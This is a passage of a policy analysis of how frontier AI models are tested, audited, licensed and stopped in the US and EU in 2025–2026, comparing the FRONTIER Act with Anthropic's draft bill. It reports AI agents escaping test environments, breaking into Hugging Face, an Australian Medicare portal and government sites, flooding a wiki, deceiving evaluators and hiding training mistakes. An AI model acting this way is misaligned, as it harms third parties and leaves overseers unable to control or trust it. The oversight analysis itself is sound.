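No American state yet requires outsiders to test frontier models, so most outside testing happens under agreements that the developer can decline. Four organisations have done much of the best-known work. METR, a Californian non-profit, measures how well models carry out long tasks on their own. Apollo Research, in London, looks for deceptive behaviour in models. The other two, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), are government bodies.

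**Time.** METR had about four weeks with OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release in August 2025, and about three with the earlier o3. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given some staff and outside groups only days to test its latest models, compared with months for GPT-4. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient. That may well be true of automated tests, but it is less convincing for outsiders who have to learn how a new model behaves.

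Outside testers don't all get the same access. For GPT-5, OpenAI let METR read the model's intermediate reasoning, which users normally can't see in full, and answered a list of questions about how it had trained the model. METR relied partly on those answers when it concluded that catastrophic risk was unlikely. Government testers have sometimes seen more. OpenAI gave the UK institute unreleased versions of its safeguards and a model with the safeguards removed, and the institute reported more than a dozen weaknesses. CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them with other methods could have taken over the user's session about half the time. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws within one business day.

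These cases are good evidence that testers with deep access find faults the developer has missed. But OpenAI chose to publish them, in a September 2025 account of its partnerships, and it might not have included a fault that it was slow to fix.

**The right to publish.** OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's report on GPT-5 before publication. METR disclosed this condition and said it applied to no other report on its website. The disclosure lets readers allow for what the report may leave out. In 2025, METR also reviewed Anthropic's own report on sabotage risk. It accepted the conclusion that the risk was very low, but published its disagreements with parts of the argument. Massachusetts would make a similar kind of review compulsory.

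CAISI published a long and unflattering evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek in September 2025. DeepSeek's models are free to download, so CAISI didn't need the company's permission to test them and wasn't risking its access to future ones. A tester that relies on a developer's goodwill to examine its next model has a reason to be more tactful.

**Who pays.** METR does not take payment from developers for evaluations, although it accepts free model access and computing credits. Taxpayers fund the two government institutes. These arrangements avoid the problem that Gujarat had, but a government may have interests of its own. When the US Commerce Department gave CAISI its present name in June 2025, it also told the centre to guard American technology against burdensome foreign regulation. An official with that task may be reluctant to announce that an American model is unsafe.

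**Late access.** TIME reported in August 2025 that Google had given the UK institute access to Gemini 2.5 Pro only after releasing the model in March. Sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its safety commitments, which the company denied. Testing after release can still lead to fixes, but it comes too late to inform the decision to release.

A tester can also get access to a model and still be unable to reach a conclusion. Anthropic gave Apollo an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in late January 2026, less than two weeks before release. The model's outputs often mentioned that it might be in a test, so Apollo thought it would learn little without substantial further experiments and gave no formal assessment. Anthropic disclosed this, and the episode does not show bad faith on its part. But a company that says outsiders "had access" to a model should also say whether they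 could reach a conclusion.

Even after a clear finding, the developer decides what to do. In 2025 Apollo tested an early version of Claude Opus 4, found that it deceived people at high rates, and advised Anthropic not to release that version even internally. Anthropic trained the model further, said it had largely fixed the problem, and released a later version with Apollo's criticism in the accompanying report. Changing the model and publishing the criticism look like uptake, but Apollo's finding applied to the early version, and readers had to rely mainly on Anthropic's own tests of the released one.

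In September 2026 Sam Altman, like Dario Amodei, offered to let outside evaluators work inside his company. A letter backed by the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton listed conditions in response, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026). Employee-like access would do much to solve the problem of depth. But employees also sign confidentiality agreements and can have their access revoked, so the terms of an evaluator's contract matter more than being on site. An embedded evaluator who needs the company's permission to publish is in much the same position as METR was with GPT-5, despite being able to see more.

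### How much assurance an audit gives

Two reports can both be labelled independent audits even if one took a week and the other a year. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, wants auditors to state how much confidence their work justifies. Its founder, Miles Brundage, who used to work at OpenAI, is the lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, which proposes four AI Assurance Levels.

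Level 1 is a time-limited audit of particular systems that relies heavily on what the company provides. It is roughly the best of current practice, and Brundage and colleagues propose it as the starting point for frontier developers in general. The paper's near-term goal for the most advanced developers is level 2, where auditors see much more non-public information and depend less on the company's word. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible and would require still deeper and more continuous checking.

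The scale makes it harder to oversell a clean result. At level 1, "no problems found" means only that the auditors saw nothing wrong in what the company showed them over a few weeks. They can't rule out that the company hid something, so a developer that advertises such an audit as proof of safety claims more than the auditors did.

Illinois does not require audits to reach any particular level, but it does require auditors to describe their methods and the information they reviewed. Readers should therefore be able to tell roughly which level an audit reached, unless the company redacts that part. An auditor who read documents in a locked room without taking notes, and never used a model, would struggle to reach level 2.

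Brundage and colleagues may gain from wider auditing, since their institute is devoted to it. But the levels make the limits of an audit easier to see, which is useful even to people who distrust the institute.

### How independence fails

Most failures leave some trace in the contract, the report or the calendar.

| Failure | How it shows |
|---|---|
| The company shops for a lenient examiner | It changes examiner soon after a critical report |
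| The examiner depends on the company's money | One developer supplies much of its income, or also buys consulting from it |
| The examiner and the company share staff | People move between the two, or evaluate former colleagues |
| The job is too narrow | The report covers procedures, but the press release speaks of safety |
| The plan is too vague to break | Key promises contain "may" or "as appropriate" |
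| The examiner sees too little | The methods section lists only documents or the public product |
| The examiner has too little time | Access begins days before the release |
| The examiner tests the wrong version | The company changes the model after testing, with no retest |
| The company controls publication | The examiner needs approval, or says nothing after getting access |
| Redactions hide the findings | The blacked-out parts include results as well as technical details |

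Any of these can have an innocent explanation. A company may change auditors over price, and a small evaluator in a new field may have only two or three possible clients. A single entry therefore proves little, and it is more useful to compare how the company treats examiners when results are good and when they are bad. If an examiner gets four weeks and full publication when the findings are favourable, but a late start and heavy redactions when they are not, scarcity no longer explains the difference well.

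## Ask who grants the licence and who can stop a model

The strongest responses to an examiner's report are refusing a model a licence and shutting down one already in use. A reader should find out who holds each power, what they have to prove and how quickly they can use it.

### From licensing developers to licensing examiners

In May 2023, Sam Altman proposed to the Senate that a new agency should license AI work above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke the licence of a company that broke its safety standards. OpenAI's written testimony suggested licensing or registration for both developing and releasing the most capable models. At the same hearing, Christina Montgomery of IBM opposed a new agency and argued for rules on particular uses of AI.

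Two Senate proposals followed within four months, but Congress passed neither. Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wanted an independent body to license developers of advanced general-purpose models such as GPT-4. Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham's bill would have licensed the largest online platforms rather than AI models as such.

In 2024 the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, published a model bill that would require permits for the most dangerous AI systems. Will Duffield of the Cato Institute called it an unconstitutional system of "prior restraint", the American legal term for a government ban on speech before it occurs. In *RTFB*, Mowshowitz replied that he expected this from Cato. He argued that Congress needs warnings about unconstitutional bills, but only from people who can tell a bill with no chance of surviving in court from one that might. Still, anyone proposing that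 officials approve software before its release has to answer the constitutional objection.

By May 2025 Altman had changed position, telling another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI. This contradicted OpenAI's 2023 testimony, which had supported licensing for releases as well as companies. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes a political shift over the same period, from concern about safety to federal opposition to state rules. Altman supported licensing when many policymakers were worried about safety, and opposed approval when the government was worried about overregulation. He may have changed his mind for good reasons, but neither position required OpenAI to give up much when he took it.

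Some of the 2026 proposals license the examiners instead of the developers. This avoids one of the problems Guha and colleagues found with licensing developers, because no official has to approve each of a model's frequent updates. But it also means that nobody outside the company has to approve a release, so someone needs the power to stop a released model if it turns out to be dangerous.

### Permission without a licensing law

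The US government had some control over models in mid-2026 even without a licensing law. An executive order in June set up a voluntary scheme for companies to share models with federal evaluators. Such a scheme can become a form of informal permission if a company waits for officials' reaction before releasing a model. That permission lacks the published standard, deadline and right of appeal that a licensing law would normally provide.

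The government also acted more forcefully by sending Anthropic an export control directive, after which the company took its Mythos and Fable 5 models offline for everyone. Anthropic responded that the government should block models only through a fair and transparent evaluation process. Mowshowitz thinks officials should be able to take a model down first and argue about it later, but he calls this use of the power terrible and ad hoc. He thinks it permanently damaged relations with American allies and American technology's reputation for reliability.

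Anthropic was also fighting in court the Pentagon's decision to blacklist it as a supply chain risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. The company therefore had recent experience of a hostile government when it drafted its own rules for blocking a model.

### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on 23 July 2026 with four cosponsors from both parties. *Congress moves at tech pace* traces it to a 269-page discussion draft published seven weeks earlier. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three tiers, and developers in each tier must also meet the duties of the tiers below it.

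| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model above 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model, report serious incidents |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Publish a safety framework, hire an annual compliance auditor, register |
| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years | Hire a licensed verifier for continuing assessment |

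A company must meet both the revenue test and the spending test to enter a higher tier. A laboratory that has spent $3 billion without selling anything therefore stays in the lowest tier, where it doesn't have to publish a framework or submit to an outside examiner. The government could still stop its model in an emergency but might not learn of the danger in time. The regulator, an Under Secretary of Commerce, can raise the thresholds but not lower them. The bill does not fund the Under Secretary's new office.

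Like a licence, the registration rule bars a large developer from developing or operating a frontier model without a disclosure statement on file. But the statement only covers matters such as ownership and contact details, and the bill gives officials no power to refuse it because a model is unsafe. The penalty for having no statement is $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year, which a company of that size could easily afford.

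The verifiers need a licence. Before granting one, the Under Secretary must find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every part of its plan for assessing models is adequate. A licensed verifier gets access to the developer's unredacted records, staff and systems. It reports to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months.

The Under Secretary must revoke a verifier's licence if models it verified turn out to lack acceptable protection. A verifier keeps its licence if it reported the fault and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. This gives verifiers a reason to report faults even to clients they hope to keep. The threat of losing the licence matters more because the bill protects verifiers from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless someone can prove wilful misconduct. Developers would still choose their own verifiers,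 but only from those with a licence.

The standard the verifiers apply is weaker than it sounds. Protection is "acceptable" if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account how likely and how large each is. In the simplest reading, a model passes if

B > p × L

where B is the anticipated benefit, p is the probability of a catastrophe and L is the loss it would cause. With invented figures, a model expected to bring $50 billion in benefits could pass with a 4% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, because the expected loss is only $40 billion. Most people would not call that safe. The Under Secretary could set stricter minimum requirements for assessments, but the definition would remain in the statute.

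Emergency orders use a different test. The Secretary of Commerce may suspend or restrict any frontier developer's model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, regardless of its benefits. The order can cover training and internal use as well as sales. It also extends to modified versions and to later models trained largely on the original's outputs, so a company could not escape it by adjusting and renaming the model. A violation costs up to $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully breaks an order could face up to ten years in prison.

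### The draft that Anthropic circulated

Politico published Anthropic's draft federal bill on 16 October 2026. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) describes a 37-page text last edited on 29 September. The draft was unfinished: its findings section was empty, and its penalties were blank or in brackets. It does not name Anthropic, but Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, has confirmed that it came from the company.

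*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) and *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) describe the bill's main provisions.

| Provision | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Above 10²⁶ operations | Above 10²⁵ operations |
| Who may examine them | Verifiers with a government licence | Evaluators who register and certify themselves |
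| Standards for examiners | The Under Secretary sets them | None, and Commerce has no power to set any |
| How often examiners report | At least every six months | Every 180 days |
| Deadline for reporting an imminent risk | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who can stop a model | The Secretary of Commerce | A federal court in Washington, if Commerce petitions it |
| Weight the court gives to officials | Overturns a final order only if it is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful | None, because the court decides every question itself |
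| Harm to the developer | Not part of the emergency test | The court must consider it |
| Length of the first suspension | Up to 45 days | 45 days |

Both texts would override state rules on the same subjects. They also use the same basic threshold for a catastrophe as the recent state laws.

The draft sets no standards for evaluators and gives Commerce no way to decide who is competent to do the work. This is a more serious weakness than letting a developer pay its evaluator, which the draft, like the Illinois audit law, allows if the fee does not depend on the result. The omission also departs from what Anthropic published in June, when Amodei called for evaluators and wrote that governments and industry should set standards for them and make sure they have enough funding and access. Only the call for evaluators became a duty in the draft.

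### One dangerous finding under both texts

Suppose a very large developer has been selling a new model for two weeks when its outside examiner finds a simple way around the safeguards. Using it, the examiner can get the model to give unpublished help with a biological weapon. The examiner concludes that the risk is imminent, but the company disputes this and keeps the model on sale.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the latest possible dates would be as follows if the Secretary of Commerce acted on day 4.

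| Day | Who acts | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Verifier | Concludes that the risk is imminent |
| 3 | Verifier | Must have referred the matter to the Secretary |
| 4 | Secretary | Issues a provisional order, which takes effect when the company receives it |
| 7 | Secretary | Must have sent Congress a copy and the reasons |
| 14 | Company | Must have applied for a hearing if it wants one |
| 44 | Secretary | Must have held the hearing and decided |
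| 49 | Secretary | Must have issued a final order, or the suspension ends |
| 139 | Secretary | Must have renewed the final order on fresh findings, or it ends |

The Secretary would normally have to warn the company first and give it a chance to fix the fault. In an emergency, the Secretary can skip that step by explaining in writing why there is no time. At the hearing, the government has to show "adequate evidence" for the order, and the company can see the information behind it. If the company repairs its safeguards so that the risk is no longer imminent, the Secretary must lift the order.

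A verifier must refer an imminent danger to the Secretary within three days, but the Secretary has no deadline to act. The Secretary only has to consider an emergency order and could take months to decide. State attorneys general who have asked for such referrals would learn about the danger, but they could not issue an emergency order themselves.

Under Anthropic's draft, the evaluator would also have to tell Commerce by day 3. Commerce would then have to prepare its own detailed case and petition the court, because the court would give the evaluator's findings no special weight. The model could stay on sale until a judge ordered otherwise. If Commerce persuaded the judge that the risk was foreseeable and imminent and came from a cause the draft covers, such as a biological weapon, the first suspension would last 45 days.

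Both texts therefore rely on a government that wants to act. But under the FRONTIER Act the model can be off the market during a dispute, while under Anthropic's draft it stays on the market until the government wins.

The better default depends on the cost of a mistake. Suppose the examiner has a 20% chance of being right, and that if the examiner is right, each day on the market carries a 1% chance of a catastrophe costing $100 billion. The expected damage from leaving the model up is 0.2 × 0.01 × $100 billion = $200 million a day. If a shutdown costs the company and its users $100 million a day, officials should suspend the model first, even though the examiner is probably wrong. If the examiner has only a 5% chance of being right, the expected damage falls to $50 million a day and the model should stay up. These numbers are invented, and nobody would know the real ones in an emergency.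 For catastrophic risks, this reasoning supports a quick suspension, as long as the examiner is competent enough for the finding to be informative. The weaker the standards for examiners, the less weight officials should give a finding.

### The critics

Safety advocates mostly criticised the same two features of Anthropic's draft, the unlicensed evaluators and the difficulty of blocking a model. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, quoted by Hashim, argued that evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". A licence alone would not prevent this, as the Gujarat audits showed, but the FRONTIER Act's licence is stronger because a verifier can lose it over a bad assessment.

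Nathan Calvin, now general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the draft made him "viscerally angry" because it directs the court to consider the harm that blocking a model would do to the developer, its users and the public, but not the harm that could follow from not blocking it. He is right about the wording, but the imbalance is smaller than it sounds, because the government must first prove an imminent risk of mass harm, and a judge would hardly ignore that danger. Still, the wording lets the company's lawyers argue from lost revenue, which the FRONTIER Act's emergency test leaves out.

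Calvin's larger complaint is that the draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk. He thinks this would probably make it harder than it is today to get an order blocking a frontier model. If he is right, the draft would reduce the existing power to stop a model while appearing to create a new one.

Hashim also objected that under the draft, Commerce could never define what counts as a safe model, so stronger rules would need another act of Congress. That is a strange choice for Anthropic, which expects AI to advance quickly. He nevertheless credited the draft with real improvements on the FRONTIER Act. It has good provisions on company security, and it addresses models that escape containment and AI systems that automate AI research. Its computing threshold is also ten times lower, so it covers more models, although it makes each one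 harder to stop.

### The defence

Cimino's statement, which Mowshowitz reproduces with his own replies, makes the best case for involving a court. Cimino wrote that the power to halt a model is substantial and that the law should guard against its abuse. He wanted a court that could act quickly in an emergency, as courts already can over dangerous workplaces and chemicals, while applying a meaningful standard. He also agreed that the standard should not be so high that the government never uses the power.

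The fear of abuse is reasonable. Under the FRONTIER Act, a Secretary could suspend a company's best model on a "preliminary determination", and courts could hear only constitutional challenges until the order became final, which could take 45 days. At its reported revenue rate, Anthropic takes in about $8 billion in that time. Suspending one model would cost it only part of this, but a hostile official could still get a lot of cooperation by threatening to do so.

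However, the FRONTIER Act already contains a protection against arbitrary action that the defence tends to omit. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, emergency orders would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. A company could ask a court to strike down any other attempt. The Secretary also could not repeat a provisional order without materially different facts.

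Anthropic's draft likewise bars other agencies and officials from suspending a model, according to Stanciuc. But Cimino says the draft does not replace the government's export controls or other national security powers. If so, it might not have prevented the directive that took Fable 5 offline. The FRONTIER Act might have prevented that directive if officials had issued it mainly because they feared an imminent catastrophe.

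Mowshowitz takes the risk of abuse seriously but concludes that Anthropic put its business interests first. He notes that American workplace safety law, one of Cimino's own comparisons, lets the government get a temporary restraining order without first notifying the employer. He wants a formal power to take a model down immediately, followed by a quick challenge in court. The FRONTIER Act provides that power but delays the court challenge.

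An amendment could fix this by letting a judge hear the company's objection within a week while the order stayed in force. That would protect companies from a vindictive official, which Anthropic has good reason to want. The draft goes further than this protection requires by keeping the model on sale until the government wins. It also omits standards for evaluators, which does nothing to protect companies from such an official. On those two points, the draft looks more like a weakening of oversight than a correction.

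Anthropic's Cimino responded to the criticism by promising to revise the language on state law, which Stanciuc reports the company called "not precise enough". He said the states should keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a developer's ability to shut down a model. He offered only further dialogue on blocking models. In December, Amodei acknowledged mistakes. He said that some congressional offices had asked for the text and that his team had gone beyond its intended task, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*. A request from Congress would explain why the draft existed, but not why it left out standards the company had called for in June. A revised draft would be better evidence of acceptance than the apology.

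### What OpenAI has endorsed

The FRONTIER Act, which OpenAI endorsed in September 2026, puts third-party reviews and emergency orders in separate parts of the bill, and a company could want the reviews without the orders. Anyone citing OpenAI's support should therefore ask whether it extends to the Secretary's power to suspend a model, and whether it would continue if an amendment removed the verifiers' licences.

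The federal law OpenAI endorsed would require a company of its size to have a licensed verifier with access to its staff and systems. OpenAI would benefit because the law would also displace the Massachusetts evaluations it opposes. Assessments would take place every six months instead of every 120 days, but the examiners' findings could lead to a shutdown, so endorsing the law is not an obvious way to escape oversight.

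OpenAI had published its own blueprint for a federal framework by June. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticised the blueprint for presenting its duties as a simple list when they had to be met in sequence and had unstated prerequisites. Its most important requirements, including the third-party audits, depended on evaluation methods that did not yet exist. The FRONTIER Act has the same problem but addresses it more openly, by requiring each prospective verifier to propose its methods and letting the government refuse a licence if they are inadequate. OpenAI's endorsement is worth considerably more if it supports that power of refusal as well as the reviews.

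## Follow what happens when something goes wrong

Officials can use a power to stop a model only if they know something is wrong with it. The developer is usually the first to know, and has reasons to keep quiet. For each incident, a reader should write down when it happened, when the company noticed, when it told the people affected, when it told an authority and when the public found out. It also helps to record who noticed first, because a company that reports its own failure has behaved differently from one that confirms a journalist's story.

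### What makes a reporting rule work

The most important part of a reporting rule is its definition of a reportable incident, because the company decides whether an event meets it. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, staff investigate a possible incident, then decide whether it meets the legal criteria for reporting. Some criteria give the company more discretion than others. An outsider can later check whether a model entered someone else's computer without permission, but whether an event shows a material increase in catastrophic risk is a judgement that the company's lawyers make first.

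The reporting deadline has to be short enough for a warning to be useful, so early reports will be incomplete. A good rule lets the company correct them later. The recipient needs enough expertise to understand the report and enough power to demand more information. Employees need protection if they report a problem that the company hasn't. Other developers need to hear the lessons, since their systems may have the same fault.

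### Four sets of rules

The state rules below come mainly from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and the Illinois General Assembly's May text. The Illinois text has the same reporting deadlines and recipients as the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*. New York's amended act uses nearly the same definitions as the California and Illinois texts, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. In the EU, the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents without undue delay, and the Code of Practice sets specific deadlines.

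| Rule | What a developer must report | Deadline | Recipient | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Death or injury after someone tampers with or steals a model, or after loss of control; catastrophic harm; a model that deceives its developer in a way that shows materially higher catastrophic risk | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority such as the police in the 24-hour case | January 2026 |
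| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Nearly the same as California | 72 hours, or 24 if death or serious injury is imminent | New office in the Department of Financial Services | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | The same as California | 72 hours from having facts that support a reasonable belief, or 24 if death or serious injury is imminent | Emergency management agency and attorney general | January 2027 |
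| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; violations of fundamental rights; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; serious cybersecurity breaches | From awareness: 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Code since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |

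Illinois gives companies a fifth of the time California does to report an incident, and its deadline is harder to postpone. A developer in California can argue that it had not "discovered" an incident until its investigation ended. In Illinois, the reporting period begins once the company has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. Illinois also sends the report to the attorney general, who can sue, while California sends it to a disaster agency that can review it and pass it on.

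But the state definitions are narrower than the ones legislators started with. SB 1047 would have covered a model acting on its own without a user's request, and a critical failure of the controls on a model, if either demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. The version of the RAISE Act that passed in June 2025 had a similar list. SB 53 and its copies mostly cover only events in which someone is hurt. The only near miss they cover is a model deceiving its own developer, and the deception must show a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

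One argument for a narrow definition is that trivial reports could overwhelm a small state office. The numbers from 2026 show no sign of that many reports, though. OpenAI has published 19 cases covering most of a year, or about two a month.

Protection for employees has a similar gap. California and Illinois protect the staff responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents. In California these employees can go to the attorney general or a federal authority if they have reasonable cause to believe the company has broken the act or created a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. Someone who saw the company leave a smaller breach unreported might have to rely on older Californian law, which protects employees who disclose what they reasonably believe is illegal.

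Both states also exempt the reports from public-records requests. That may make companies more candid, but outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI reported any of its 19 cases to California. Illinois will publish anonymised summaries of incidents, with the first due by January 2029, two years after the reporting duty begins.

### The Medicare breach in days

In June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of a public model broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, while researching medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of emails and texts tabled in the Australian parliament.

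| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal and retrieves public and non-public data | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff find the email in a daily check of the inbox | 84 |
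| 19 September | The prime minister's office knows | 92 |

OpenAI told the agency by email that it had found no evidence that the model reached patient records or personal information, and offered a briefing and supporting evidence. But it sent the email to an address meant for security tips from the public, where the message sat for almost 36 hours. The government was also responsible for part of the delay, because it then took more than a week to tell its own prime minister. But OpenAI had already waited 29 days after recording the breach. Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, complained that the company had taken "way too long", as Kobie (2026) reported in *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*.

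Counting from 12 August shows how late the email would have been under each rule, if the rule had applied.

| Rule | Last day to report | Days late on 10 September | Would it have applied? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 27 August | 14 | In force, but the breach caused no injury or catastrophe and did not deceive OpenAI |
| New York | 15 August | 26 | No: not yet in force, and nearly the same definition |
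| Illinois | 15 August | 26 | No: not yet in force, and the same definition |
| EU, serious cybersecurity breach | 17 August | 24 | Possibly, depending on how serious it was and whether the Act covers testing |
| EU, other serious harm | 27 August | 14 | Probably not, since little harm is known |

So an AI agent could break into a foreign government's computer without triggering any of the three state laws, even if all of them had been in force. None of the rules would have required OpenAI to tell Australia either. A company could report an incident fully to regulators in California or the EU without telling the victim, who might then learn of it from the news.

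Every deadline also starts when the company learns of the incident. Here, OpenAI took up to 54 days of the 83-day delay to discover the breach, which it found in a retrospective review of billions of training and evaluation runs. A law meant to give earlier warning would have to require developers to monitor their models during testing as well as report what they find.

OpenAI says it waited the other 29 days so that it could finish investigating and give agencies a detailed account, though it admits it should have shared preliminary findings sooner (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email*, 2026). Wanting to be accurate is a fair reason to delay a public statement, but a poor one for not warning an agency about a security flaw in its server, because someone else could be exploiting it.

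### Nineteen cases and a wiki

The Medicare breach was one of several incidents that came to light after July, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. By mid-October the company had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). Most had happened in May or June and came out months later. The latest four dated from June, and OpenAI did not learn of three of them until August or September. It labelled two of the four critical. In one, a model bypassed the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data.

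OpenAI had been less open about another incident. On 4 September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported that the company's agents had written roughly 17,000 posts on a German software developers' wiki that had been nearly inactive for a decade. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the incident. Reuters found that the company's leaders had known about it for weeks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*.

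OpenAI replied that it had treated the wiki as a case of misalignment, behaviour its developers did not authorise or want, and that nobody had a clear standard for reporting such cases. The Next Web points out that OpenAI had signed the EU Code, which does set reporting deadlines, but concedes that an abandoned wiki full of agents' posts fits none of the Code's categories. OpenAI was therefore largely right about the rules, though it could have told the wiki's owner without a rule requiring it.

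On 16 September OpenAI published its own standard, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Any employee can flag a case and, if overruled, appeal to senior leaders. Cases ready for disclosure become public within six business days, and those needing a minor investigation within 12. Larger investigations follow a slower track, which generally covers complex cases involving third parties (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*).

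The framework therefore sets its firmest deadlines for the cases least likely to have hurt an outsider. A public post about an unrepaired weakness can help attackers, so some delay in publishing makes sense, and OpenAI says it may issue an initial notice before an investigation ends. But the framework would be much stronger with a separate, short deadline for privately warning anyone the model has affected.

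Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that the company was acting voluntarily because the industry had no explicit disclosure standards, and that it hoped its reports would inform future rules. The published cases are good evidence for taking this seriously, because they include models that tried to hide mistakes during training. Outsiders would have had almost no chance of discovering these, and a company concerned only with its image would have left them out. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, credits OpenAI with pausing internal use of a model to build new safeguards and with explaining the problem in detail, though he thinks the underlying misalignment remains.

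Disclosure may also have become faster. The most recent of the 19 cases happened on 6 October and was public by the 16th, at most eight business days later. Most of the others took months, though one fast disclosure doesn't establish a trend.

Voluntary disclosure still lets the company choose the cases, the wording and the timing. OpenAI wrote to Australia less than a week after the wiki story broke, but readers can't tell from the date alone whether the investigation had just ended or the company expected more leaks. Ranking developers by how many incidents they publish would also be a mistake, because a company that publishes none may have had fewer accidents or may have looked less hard for them.

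Disclosure comes closest to uptake when outsiders can act on it. Australia set up a taskforce, and the breach has strengthened the government's case for an AI safety law in 2027. After the Hugging Face break-in, 15 American states demanded that OpenAI preserve evidence, and California's attorney general is reportedly investigating. These responses didn't depend on the new AI laws, whose definitions barely cover the incidents.

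### The Commission's planned investigations

The European Commission has gone further in demanding information. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose Claude model broke into three outside organisations during tests, had both handed over documents voluntarily. The Commission's AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report described in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said such requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring how people use models.

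On 4 December 2026, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it was assessing the companies' replies. The maximum fine is 3% of yearly sales (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). At Anthropic's reported revenue rate of $65 billion a year, that would be nearly $2 billion, compared with $1 million for a first violation in Illinois.

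The main legal obstacle is that the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Lawyers who doubt the Commission's case argue that this exemption covers both break-ins because they happened during tests. The Commission can reply that developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce risks arising from development, and people familiar with its thinking say the incidents could count as a failure to do so. The exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act seems to mean planned trials, which would not include an escape.

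The exemption is sensible, because a university laboratory shouldn't have to involve EU regulators to run an experiment. But if it also covers a frontier developer whose model escapes and attacks third parties, the EU rules won't apply at the stage when most of the known incidents of 2026 occurred. So far, outside lawyers have argued for that reading. If OpenAI or Anthropic adopts it, readers should compare that position with the company's public support for incident reporting.

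A heavy fine could also discourage other companies from disclosing incidents, since both companies reported their break-ins themselves. The Commission could reduce that risk by punishing poor containment and late reporting more heavily than incidents that a company reports promptly.

### How pilots came to report their own mistakes

American aviation faced the same problem in the 1970s. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines.

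The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were wary of it because the FAA could also fine them or suspend their licences. So the agency kept paying for the programme but asked NASA to run it, since NASA had expertise in aviation and no power to punish pilots. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in 1976 and now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year.

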